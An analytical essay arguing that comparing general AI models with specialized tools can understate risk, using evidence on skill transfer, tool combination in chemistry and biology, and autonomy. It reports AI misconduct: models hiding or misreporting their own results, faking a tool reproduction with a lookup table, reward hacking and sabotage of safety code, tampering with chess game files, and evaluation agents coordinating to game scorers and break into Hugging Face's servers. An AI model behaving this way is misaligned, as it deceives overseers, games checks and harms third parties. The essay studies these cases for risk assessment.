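*Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, a general model open to any paying customer, built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was putting a proof into a form that a computer could check. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

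Other results came from general models inside software built for research. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a PSI research system that ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026).

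On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach most of the way and says that Claude left him behind towards the end.

Claude is a general model, so this last result is better evidence about other skills than AlphaProof's medal was. But Claude had an expert mathematician to steer it, and the Navier–Stokes proof came from thousands of agents working together. Neither result is much evidence of what a single copy can do when used by somebody who doesn't know the subject. The two results are more relevant to a government or a large criminal group, which could hire experts and pay for thousands of copies.

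Companies also choose which results to announce. A company that tries its model on hundreds of open problems will probably have something to publish, even if the model fails at nearly all of them. A weak system would then lead to an announcement almost as often as a strong one, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. An evaluator should therefore ask how many problems the company tried.

Some skills have been tested directly, so we don't need to infer them from mathematics. OpenAI had tested Astra on cybersecurity, for example, so Astra's FrontierMath score should hardly affect estimates of how well it can attack software. Mathematical results matter most for skills that nobody has tested, or that would be too dangerous or slow to test.

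### What training in mathematics does to other skills

The best causal evidence comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They began by examining more than 20 open-weight models trained to reason. In most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The training method was the most consistent predictor of whether they did, but the models also differed in size, design and data, so the survey alone couldn't establish the cause.

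Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the researchers kept only solutions that ended in the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The researchers gave the original model and the trained copies twelve tests, four of them in mathematics.

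| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Copy trained by imitation | Copy trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (average of four tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| – writing code | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| – planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| – following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

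The two trained copies ended up only four points apart in mathematics. But the copy trained by reinforcement improved at writing code by about 11 points, though its training included no coding problems, while the copy trained by imitation got worse at it by about eight. The copy trained by imitation also lost more than half its accuracy on the tasks that need little reasoning. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores could not have told which copy could still follow instructions.

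Huan and colleagues suggest that imitating a large, fixed set of solutions may make a model's internal workings too specialised, whereas reinforcement learning improves its reasoning without changing them much. They asked the trained copies to write an email resigning from a job and counted the places where each copy's wording differed from what the original model would have chosen. There were 14 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 158 for the copy trained by imitation. The imitating copy often inserted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which help in solving a puzzle but have no use in a resignation email.

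The table's results have several limitations. About two-thirds of the reinforcement copy's average gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, on which the imitating copy gained slightly more. The original was a base model, not yet trained to answer questions in the form a test expects, so some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer, which almost any training would have taught. The model was also small by the standards of 2026, and none of the twelve tests measured a dangerous skill. The experiment does show that training in mathematics can either improve or damage coding ability.

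### Where Mythos's security skill came from

Anthropic has described a much larger case of transfer. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos to find and exploit software flaws, and that these abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

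If this account is correct, premise 4 would have failed badly for anyone who applied it to Mythos as a programming assistant. They could have compared it with a code-completion tool, concluded that better programming adds little risk, and missed that the same improvements had produced a system that builds attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements also made Mythos better at repairing flaws.

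The account is still weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Anthropic has not published a comparison between Mythos and a copy trained without, say, the improvements in reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much each improvement contributed. A model "not explicitly trained" to hack could still have learned relevant skills, because any large collection of code and technical writing contains material about security, and finding bugs is an ordinary part of programming. Hacking is closer to programming than to mathematics. Carlini and colleagues credit reasoning in general and don't single out mathematics, so their statement only indirectly supports the idea that better mathematics makes a model a better hacker.

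### Training that changes conduct

Transfer can also affect how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models continued to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for programming.

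Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect. The second control shows that insecure code alone doesn't cause the change. It seems to matter that the user hadn't asked for insecure code. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would mean that the narrow training removed restraints rather than teaching the model anything like malice.

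Later experiments found similar effects from other kinds of training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reported the effect in models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice, including a model with only half a billion parameters. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) described a case closer to normal practice. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

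None of these experiments used mathematics problems with correct answers, which are probably more like the harmless secure code than the insecure code, so they don't suggest that learning algebra makes a model malicious. They do show that narrow training can change how a general model behaves on tasks outside that training. A fuzzer has no behaviour outside fuzzing, so comparing its output with a model's can't reveal this kind of change.

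### Skills that don't carry over

There is a lot of evidence on the other side. AISLE's small models already showed how uneven skill can be within a single kind of task, since they all recognised one software flaw but mostly struggled to analyse another. The largest models are uneven too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 40 benchmarks, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

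Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Mollick (2026) calls this sort of profile "jagged" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He found Fable 5.2 often as good as a human expert, yet well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says the gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes.

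Among the leading models in these results, the best at mathematics is not always the best at programming. Skill in mathematics could still be a good predictor of skill in programming across all models. Height helps predict who could play professional basketball, but it is much less useful for predicting which professional is the best player, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, the leading models are all strong at mathematics, so a three-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 is compatible with a strong connection between mathematics and programming across the hundreds of weaker models.

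Epoch AI's tests of research ability count more strongly against the idea that mathematical skill carries over widely. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to have models invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper on it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours to devise a new method, test it and beat a strong existing one.

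Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human method, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers corrected for the slowdown and excluded gains that Sol had obtained by illegitimate means. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol left them out of its report entirely.

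Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing the published method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several bad results. So part of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea.

In a separate study with similar results, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no real progress on the research questions. The original researchers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reasons included poor judgement about what is worth publishing and reluctance to abandon a failing approach. The team's article in AI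 as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers has led people to overestimate how close AI is to automating research.

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on eleven tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. The unmet requirements can involve mistakes like Astra's in one pilot experiment. It capped answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

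In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. One of them, Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 on the Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on the index. The benchmarks therefore seem to leave out something that matters at work.

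Falling short on these tasks does not always mean that skill failed to transfer. A score of 65% is below an employee's standard, but it may be far above what a model without strong reasoning would score. Epoch AI had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. Owen and Bye add that recent models do much better at research than those of a year earlier. Mathematical skill and research skill could both be rising, with research starting from a lower level.

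The models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to judge what mattered. Mathematics is clearly defined in this way, because a proof is either valid or not, and a model can use a proof checker to find out. Much of hacking is similar, since an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. So a mathematical breakthrough is probably better evidence about a model's ability to attack software than about its ability to direct a research programme, even though research sounds closer to mathematics. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback than mathematics or hacking, so a proof is weaker evidence about a model's ability to do it.

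### When a theorem should change an estimate of risk

A mathematical result should raise an estimate of risk when a general model produced it, weaker models could not have done the same, and nobody has yet tested the dangerous skill directly. The increase should be larger for skills that depend on long chains of reasoning with a clear test of success. Suppose a system that can do task B has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious incident, and a system that can't do B has no chance of causing one. In the earlier example, the proof raised the probability that the system can do B from 20% to 43%, which raises the yearly risk from 0.4% to about 0.9%.

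The estimate of other skills should not change if the mathematics result came from a program that can only do mathematics, or from a general model on a test that most models already pass. It also should not change if the general model only sent the problem to a mathematics-only program.

New information about how a system succeeded can bring the estimate back down. Suppose the company in the example later reveals that it built special search software for this one theorem, and that a system unable to do B would have succeeded with the same software 80% of the time, instead of 30%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to about 1.1, and the estimate drops from 43% to 22%. A failure can lower it further. Epoch AI's results, for example, are a good reason to lower the estimated probability that the models of mid-2026 could improve their successors without human help, whatever they had achieved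 in mathematics.

Occasionally a mathematical result is dangerous in itself. Much of the encryption that protects online payments relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, so a fast factoring method would do immediate harm, even if it came from a program with no other abilities. That risk belongs to D(task), and recognizing it requires no argument about transfer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry this risk, because knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't give anyone a faster way to factor.

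When a direct test of the dangerous skill is easy and safe to run, a surprising theorem is mainly a reason to run it. A well-designed test could easily have a likelihood ratio of 20. If the system in the example then passed, the estimate would rise from 43% to about 94%, and the theorem would have contributed much less to the final estimate than the test. A failed test is harder to interpret, because a model can fail when it lacks a good scaffold or enough attempts, as the code tests showed.

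## Composition: what chemistry shows about combining tools

Evaluators usually test a model by itself, but people often use it alongside other software. The combination can do things that neither part can do alone, which is another way for premise 4 to fail. Chemistry is a good field for studying this because chemists have had specialized planning software for decades and have recently started connecting language models to it.

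### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes when owning one makes the other less useful, as with butter and margarine, and complements when owning one makes the other more useful, as with a printer and ink. The comparison argument assumes that the general system and the specialized tool are substitutes. That is right for the pocket calculator, since someone who owns one gains nothing from a language model's ability to multiply. But a language model that can operate a synthesis planner is a complement to it, because the model is more useful to someone who has a planner.

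The same distinction applies to risk. Let R(neither) be the risk with neither the tool nor the general system available, and R(system) the risk with only the general system. The two are substitutes if

R(both) − R(tool) < R(system) − R(neither),

and complements if the left side is larger. The left side is what the system adds to a world that has the tool, which the comparison argument says is small. The right side is what the system would have added to a world without the tool. If the two are complements, the tool's existence is a reason to worry more about the system.

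The answer can differ between users. A chemist who runs a planner every day may gain little from an assistant that also plans routes, while a novice who can't install the planner might gain a lot from a system that installs and runs it. If Sandbrink is right that language models mainly widen access and design tools mainly raise the ceiling, a language model that operates a design tool could do both.

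### A project as a chain of steps

Suppose a project has n steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In this invented example, a project has five steps and an unaided person has a 50% chance at each.

| Help available | Chance at each step | Chance of finishing |
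|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 at all five | 3% |
| A tool that perfects one step | 1 at one, 0.5 at four | 6% |
| A general system that helps with every step | 0.8 at all five | 33% |
| Both | 1 at one, 0.8 at four | 41% |

The general system is worse than the tool at the tool's own step (0.8 against 1), but it raises the chance of finishing from 6% to 41% for people who already have the tool. The whole 35-point gain comes from the other four steps, so it belongs to D(other). Someone who compared the two only on the tool's step would find premise 1 true and wrongly conclude that the system adds nothing. Without the tool, the system would have added only about 30 points, so the two are complements.

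Now suppose the system helps only with the tool's step, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. Without the tool, the chance of finishing rises from 3% to 5%. With the tool, the system adds nothing, because the person already does that step perfectly. In this case the system and the tool are substitutes, and the comparison argument is sound.

Even if a defender of the argument also compared the system with the specialized tools for the other four steps, these comparisons would leave out the work between the steps. Suppose each of five tools succeeds 95% of the time when it gets the right input. The user has to turn each tool's output into the next tool's input, and succeeds half the time. With four such hand-offs, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵ × 0.5⁴, or about 5%. A general system that performs none of the five steps, but raises the chance of success at each hand-off to 90%, would raise the chance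 of finishing to about 51%. The system would make finishing about ten times as likely, even though the tools would do better in every single-step comparison.

### Linked steps and blocked steps

The steps in a real project are rarely independent, because a person who is good at one is often good at the others. In the extreme case, half of all people succeed at every step and the other half fail at every step. Each step still has a 50% success rate, but half of all projects succeed, rather than 3%. A tool that perfects one step would make no difference, since the people who need it would fail at the other four. To help them, a system would have to help with all five.

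People can also retry failed steps. If each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success, someone who can make up to three attempts has an 87.5% chance of completing that step and a 51% chance of completing five such steps. This works only if the person notices each failure and is able to try again, so an assistant that spots mistakes well could be very valuable even if its first suggestions are mediocre.

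The most important limit is a step with almost no chance of success. If someone has a 1% chance of obtaining a necessary material, perfecting the other four steps can't raise the chance of finishing above 1%. Raising the chance of success at each of those four steps from 50% to 80% would increase the overall chance more than sixfold, from 0.06% to 0.4%, but the project would still almost certainly fail.

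Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* that their synthesis planner, ReTriP, can propose a route to a molecule but doesn't get anyone past the regulatory and physical barriers to buying chemicals. Laboratory work may be another barrier. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, write that chemistry is thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as a feel for what is about to go wrong. The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that agents are increasingly good at planning and coordinating work but still struggle with hands-on laboratory tasks and open-ended troubleshooting.

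The position paper concludes that near-term concern should shift towards actors who can pair agents with well-equipped facilities, especially well-funded groups. The chain model supports this, because a group that has already dealt with the blocked step benefits fully from improvements at other steps, while a novice stuck at that step gains almost nothing. It is less certain how firmly novices are stuck, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice explained much of what had looked like poor laboratory technique.

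### Planning backwards from a molecule

Retrosynthesis means planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it. Isoamyl acetate, which smells of bananas, is an easy example. A chemist looks for a bond that a known reaction could form, imagines cutting it, and gets two simpler molecules, isoamyl alcohol and acetic acid (the acid in vinegar). Suppliers sell both, so the plan is complete after one step. If they didn't sell one of them, the chemist would repeat the process on that molecule.

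This is difficult because most molecules offer many possible cuts, and each cut leads to further choices. Alampara and colleagues cite an estimate that a single type of reaction and a few hundred building blocks can produce tens of thousands of solutions. With five types of reaction, the number is about 10²².

Chemists began writing software to plan how to make molecules in the 1960s, when E. J. Corey and Todd Wipke coded the rules of reactions by hand. Later programs extracted rules, called templates, from large collections of patents and published papers. A typical modern planner has one part that suggests how to take a molecule apart and another that selects which suggestions to follow. It stops when it reaches ingredients in a catalogue.

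### ReTriP against general models

ReTriP is a specialized language model that writes a complete route without a separate search program. Zuo and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of known routes, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right starting materials in few steps.

They tested it on RetroBench, a set of 5,838 target molecules with routes drawn from patents. A proposed route counts as correct only if its starting materials exactly match a known set and it is no longer than the known route. The general models in the table could use their reasoning modes and were given one or three worked examples. Zuo and colleagues report each model's best result across several settings.

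| System | Type | Correct on first answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReTriP, 16 passes | Specialized | 45.5% |
| RetroInText with a search program | Specialized | 42.1% |
| ReTriP, one pass | Specialized | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, one pass | General | 1.9% |
| GLM-5, one pass | General | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, one pass | General | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, one pass | General | 1.0% |

The 45.5% comes from running ReTriP on 16 different ways of writing each molecule and taking the most common answer. Its single-pass score of 39.7% is the fair one to compare with the general models, and it is still about 20 times their best score. ReTriP has 8 billion parameters, while the general models have between 397 billion and about a trillion, so size doesn't explain ReTriP's lead.

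Zuo and colleagues say the general models scored badly partly because they were unfamiliar with RetroBench's data and its definition of a starting material. ReTriP had trained on routes from the same collection. Exact matching also penalises a planner for finding a good route from different starting materials, and a model that hasn't seen the collection is more likely to do this. None of the four general models was a leading closed model, and all now have successors.

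Even allowing generously for these problems, premise 1 looks true for this task. Someone who wants to recover a known kind of route would do better with ReTriP than with one of these general models. But the test gave the general models no tools. A model that scores 1.9% by itself would score about 40% if it could run ReTriP and pass on its answers.

ReTriP also complicates the contrast between specialized and general tools, because it is a specialized tool made from a general language model, Qwen3-8B. An intermediate version trained on molecules scored 0% on RetroBench, so ReTriP's ability came from the later training on routes. AISLE's security product is also a specialized tool made from a general one.

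### SynthEx and the harder molecules

In August 2026, a different test gave nearly the opposite result. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SynthEx, a planner built on Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Natural products are molecules that living things make, and many are far more intricate than the molecules in patents. Armstrong and colleagues chose 1,098 natural products for which their source database listed no complete laboratory synthesis.

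SynthEx assigns different jobs to several copies of the model. One proposes three broad strategies for making the molecule, and another turns each strategy into a route. A third looks for reactions that wouldn't work, and a fourth repairs them. The model describes each reaction as a list of changes to individual atoms and bonds, so it doesn't have to choose from a library of templates.

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues ran AiZynthFinder, a widely used template-based planner, for up to 30 minutes on each target. They also tested a combination in which the language model broke the molecule into simpler pieces and AiZynthFinder planned how to make any piece that wasn't for sale.

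| Planner | Targets solved | Share of 1,098 |
|---|---|---|
| AiZynthFinder alone | 151 | 13.8% |
| SynthEx's language-model layer alone | 275 | 25.0% |
| The two combined | 702 | 63.9% |

These results are unusually clear evidence that the two systems are complements. Even with no overlap, the two working alone would have solved only 426 molecules between them, so the combination solved at least 276 that neither solved by itself. The language-model layer added 25 percentage points without the specialized tool, AiZynthFinder, and 50 points with it.

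The two systems were closer to substitutes on easy molecules. On a control group of 123 simple structures, AiZynthFinder solved 80% and the combination solved 95%. On the other 975 targets, the implied rates are about 5% for AiZynthFinder and 60% for the combination. A comparison on only simple molecules would have made the general model look like a minor improvement.

"Solved" means only that the route ends in ingredients that suppliers sell. Zuo and colleagues criticise this scoring because it gives full credit to routes whose reactions wouldn't work, so they chose exact matching instead. RetroBench therefore rejects some good routes, while SynthEx's solve rate includes some bad ones. The two tests also use very different molecules, and only SynthEx gave its general model a scaffold with repeated checks.

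Armstrong and colleagues asked ten chemists to rate 148 key steps without telling them whether each came from SynthEx or a published human synthesis. The chemists rated the two about equally for feasibility, elegance and overall quality, but rated SynthEx's steps slightly lower for strategic value. The steps came from 47 molecules, out of the 70 the researchers considered, for which SynthEx had found a strategy similar to the published one. The ratings therefore show that SynthEx's chemistry is good when its strategy is sound, but don't measure how often that is the case.

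No laboratory has tested the routes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers found occasional errors, and they call a route that looks sound on paper "a hypothetical evaluation, not a result". SynthEx's route to a molecule called melonine shows how much a test could matter, because an expert group had already tried its key step in the laboratory without success. SynthEx reached that step through a slightly different intermediate, which the head of the group thinks may avoid the original problem. He is a co-author of the SynthEx study, and his group intends to try this approach.

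SynthEx's repair process also shows how errors compound over a chain of steps. Its routes average about ten steps. Before repairs, the checking model flagged about 27% of the steps as unworkable, and after six rounds it flagged about 6%. If faults were independent, the chance that a ten-step route had no flagged step would rise from 4% to 54%. The true chance of a working route could be much lower, because the same underlying model proposes, checks and repairs the reactions and may miss the same mistakes each time.

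### From ChemCrow to RAND's test

In SynthEx, ordinary code passes the pieces from the language model to AiZynthFinder, and the model has no tools. Other systems let the model choose which tools to use. Two well-known early examples appeared in 2023. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. Among other things, it planned the synthesis of an insect repellent, which an automated laboratory then made. Coscientist connected GPT-4 to web search, a code interpreter and laboratory robots, and used them to run two standard reactions that join carbon atoms.

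It is hard to say which part of these systems deserves the credit. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) argues that when a language model calls a synthesis planner, the route reflects the combined system. One example it gives is Chemma, a language model adapted to chemistry. Chemists used Chemma with an optimization program to find conditions for a new case of the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common reaction in making medicines. They found a suitable solvent and catalyst component within 15 experiments, and the reaction gave a 67% yield. Unlike the SynthEx routes, this worked in a real laboratory, but the result doesn't show how well Chemma, the program or the chemists would have done alone.

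RAND's test is more informative about whether current agents can choose and run tools themselves. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues published results for seven agents built on leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. They first asked the agents to name a suitable biological tool for a task. Many agents scored at or near 80% when the question simply described what the tool should do. Scores were mostly between 30% and 70% when the agents had to work out which tool would suit a more detailed scenario.

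Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse on the scenarios. The scenarios may have been harder, because they were separate questions rather than the earlier ones with added details.

Lee and colleagues then gave each agent the code for two tools and asked it to carry out basic operations, with ten attempts at each version of the task. Most agents that didn't refuse could navigate the code and often finished the task, but few finished it every time. A single mistake in handling data often spoiled an attempt. One model frequently gave up because the computer had no graphics processor, although its instructions said it didn't need one. Lee and colleagues think a careful person checking the agent's work could have prevented many of the failures, even without knowing the tool. They did not test whether any of the outputs would work in a laboratory.

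Small failure rates matter more when an agent has to use several tools in a row. If an agent picks the right tool 80% of the time and then runs it correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds with one tool 64% of the time, but with four in a row only 17%. RAND's results are therefore good evidence that agents can operate individual tools, but not that they can manage a long project unaided.

Some evidence suggests that tools improve what models produce. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on biological design tasks and scored their answers against existing laboratory measurements. A score of zero meant an average design, and one point was one standard deviation. The pooled score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with them. The gain is fairly small, and the models with tools also had extra rounds to revise their answers. A control run with extra rounds but no tools was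 too noisy to separate the two effects.

A trial measuring how much a general system and a tool help people would need groups with neither, the tool alone, the system alone, and both. The SynthEx study effectively had all four conditions for software, since no targets are solved without a planner. The three-group trial that would settle premise 2 has no group with both, so it could show the system and the tool performing equally well but miss a large gain from using them together.

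### Writing the missing piece

Joining two tools usually means writing a small program. Suppose a perfume company wants to make a new ingredient. Its planning software lists the starting materials in a chemical notation, the supplier's website uses catalogue numbers, and the laboratory robot takes volumes in millilitres. The program has to match the notation to the catalogue, choose a pack size and divide each mass by the liquid's density. A model that can code can write this program in minutes, run it, read the error messages and try again.

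The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says that users of biological tools often have to choose a tool, run it from a command line, prepare its inputs, write custom scripts, interpret technical output and connect the tool to others. The report warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". It relies largely on expert opinion and contains no measurements of its own. But the Forum's members develop these agents, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

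Coding also matters when the tool isn't available. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from their published descriptions. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the original training data and either the paper or just its abstract, but no internet access.

One of the tools designs molecules, and its owner has never released the code. All four agents produced versions that averaged between 99% and 102% of the original's score, at a mean cost of about $13 per attempt. The abstract alone gave them enough information to do this. But the score measured only whether the tool's outputs were valid molecules, which is weak evidence that they were useful, and the original already scored almost perfectly.

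The results were worse for the most complex tool, which designs protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to match it, with average scores of about 100%, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues inspected the results and found that the agent had built a lookup table of known structures instead of reproducing the tool. No other agent clearly succeeded.

Agents that can rebuild tools weaken the common argument that a general system adds nothing because a specialized tool already does the task. If the tool's owner gives it only to approved customers, a general system that can build a working copy gives everyone else something they didn't have. The owner still has some protection, because the agents in this test received the training data, which an owner can keep private.

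### Could a person or a script join the tools?

One objection is that combining tools does not require a general system. Chemists have moved results between programs for decades, and a programmer can automate this with a fixed script. SynthEx, for example, uses ordinary code to join its two halves.

The objection is correct for people who already have those skills. If a company's chemists have connected their planner, catalogue and robot, the baseline should include the connected tools. A general system that writes the same connections may save them an afternoon without letting them do anything new. Once a script works, it is also more reliable than an agent because it handles the same kind of input the same way every time.

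It is less convincing for everyone else. A person who can't program can't write the script, and hiring a programmer costs money and involves another person, who may ask what the script is for. A script also covers only the connections its author foresaw. RAND's multiple-choice questions listed 53 biological tools, which form 2,756 ordered pairs. Most of those pairs would be useless, but nobody is likely to have written a script for every useful one. A general system can write a connecting script when a user needs it and adjust it if a tool's file format changes.

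SynthEx also shows that connecting tools is only part of composition. The code that joins its two halves is simple, but a script that ran AiZynthFinder repeatedly would still have been limited to AiZynthFinder's templates. The gain came from a general model that could propose reactions outside those templates, leaving simpler molecules for the tool to plan routes to.

Sometimes a developer turns the whole chain into a finished product that a novice can run. That product is itself a specialized tool, and the general system should be compared with it. The general system may well add little for that project if the product covers every step from the user's request to the final result. But if the product covers only the planning, the comparison leaves out any help the general system gives with the remaining steps.

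## Autonomy: when the system chooses the steps

Someone who connects a synthesis planner to a supplier's catalogue still decides what to make, which steps to take and when to give up. An autonomous system makes some of those decisions itself. Premise 4 can then fail even if a specialized tool has every skill the system has, because the system may use an ordinary skill somewhere nobody intended.

### A game of chess

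Chess engines have been better than any human for about twenty years. The best of them, notably Stockfish, are far stronger than the machines that first beat world champions, according to the chess research survey *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026). Yet Stockfish is about as safe as software can be. It takes in a position and returns a move, and no position that can arise in a game has more than 218 legal moves.

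General models play much worse. *Game Arena* (2026) had language models play chess against each other and used Stockfish to find where they went wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top with a rating of 1325, while Claude Opus 4.5 managed 236. (These ratings come from games between models, so they don't translate directly into human ones.)

In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. They told each model to beat a powerful chess engine and let it run commands on a computer. The models had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play, but they could reach the files that recorded the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game 37% of the time and won that way 6% of the time. DeepSeek R1 tried 11% of the time. In a typical case, the model rewrote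 the position so that its side was winning, and the engine resigned. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work.

Critics pointed out that the instructions told the models to win and never told them to play fairly. A person told to beat a program, with access to its files, might well wonder whether editing them was part of the puzzle. The rates were also unstable. The researchers excluded early runs, in which o1-preview tampered more often, because the rate then dropped sharply, perhaps after OpenAI updated the model. Two newer models, o1 and o3-mini, did not tamper unprompted, but a later version of the study reports that their successor o3 often did. So the 37% is a poor estimate of how often models cheat in general, and the rates show no simple trend from older models to newer ones.

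The comparison argument still fails despite these criticisms. Stockfish plays chess far better than o1-preview, anyone can download it for free, and nobody minds the risk, so the first three premises hold. Yet Stockfish carried less risk than o1-preview because it had fewer possible actions. Given the same computer and opponent, Stockfish would only play chess. The tampering didn't require skill at chess, and being bad at chess probably made it more likely.

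A language model that can only reply with a move is as harmless as Stockfish, however it arrives at the move. The danger in Palisade's study arose because the model could think of other ways to win and the setup let it try them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Editing a chess file hurts nobody. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI did something similar to a real company.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because the vulnerability didn't allow an attack, but the benchmark's developers hadn't realised this.

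Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many of the agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

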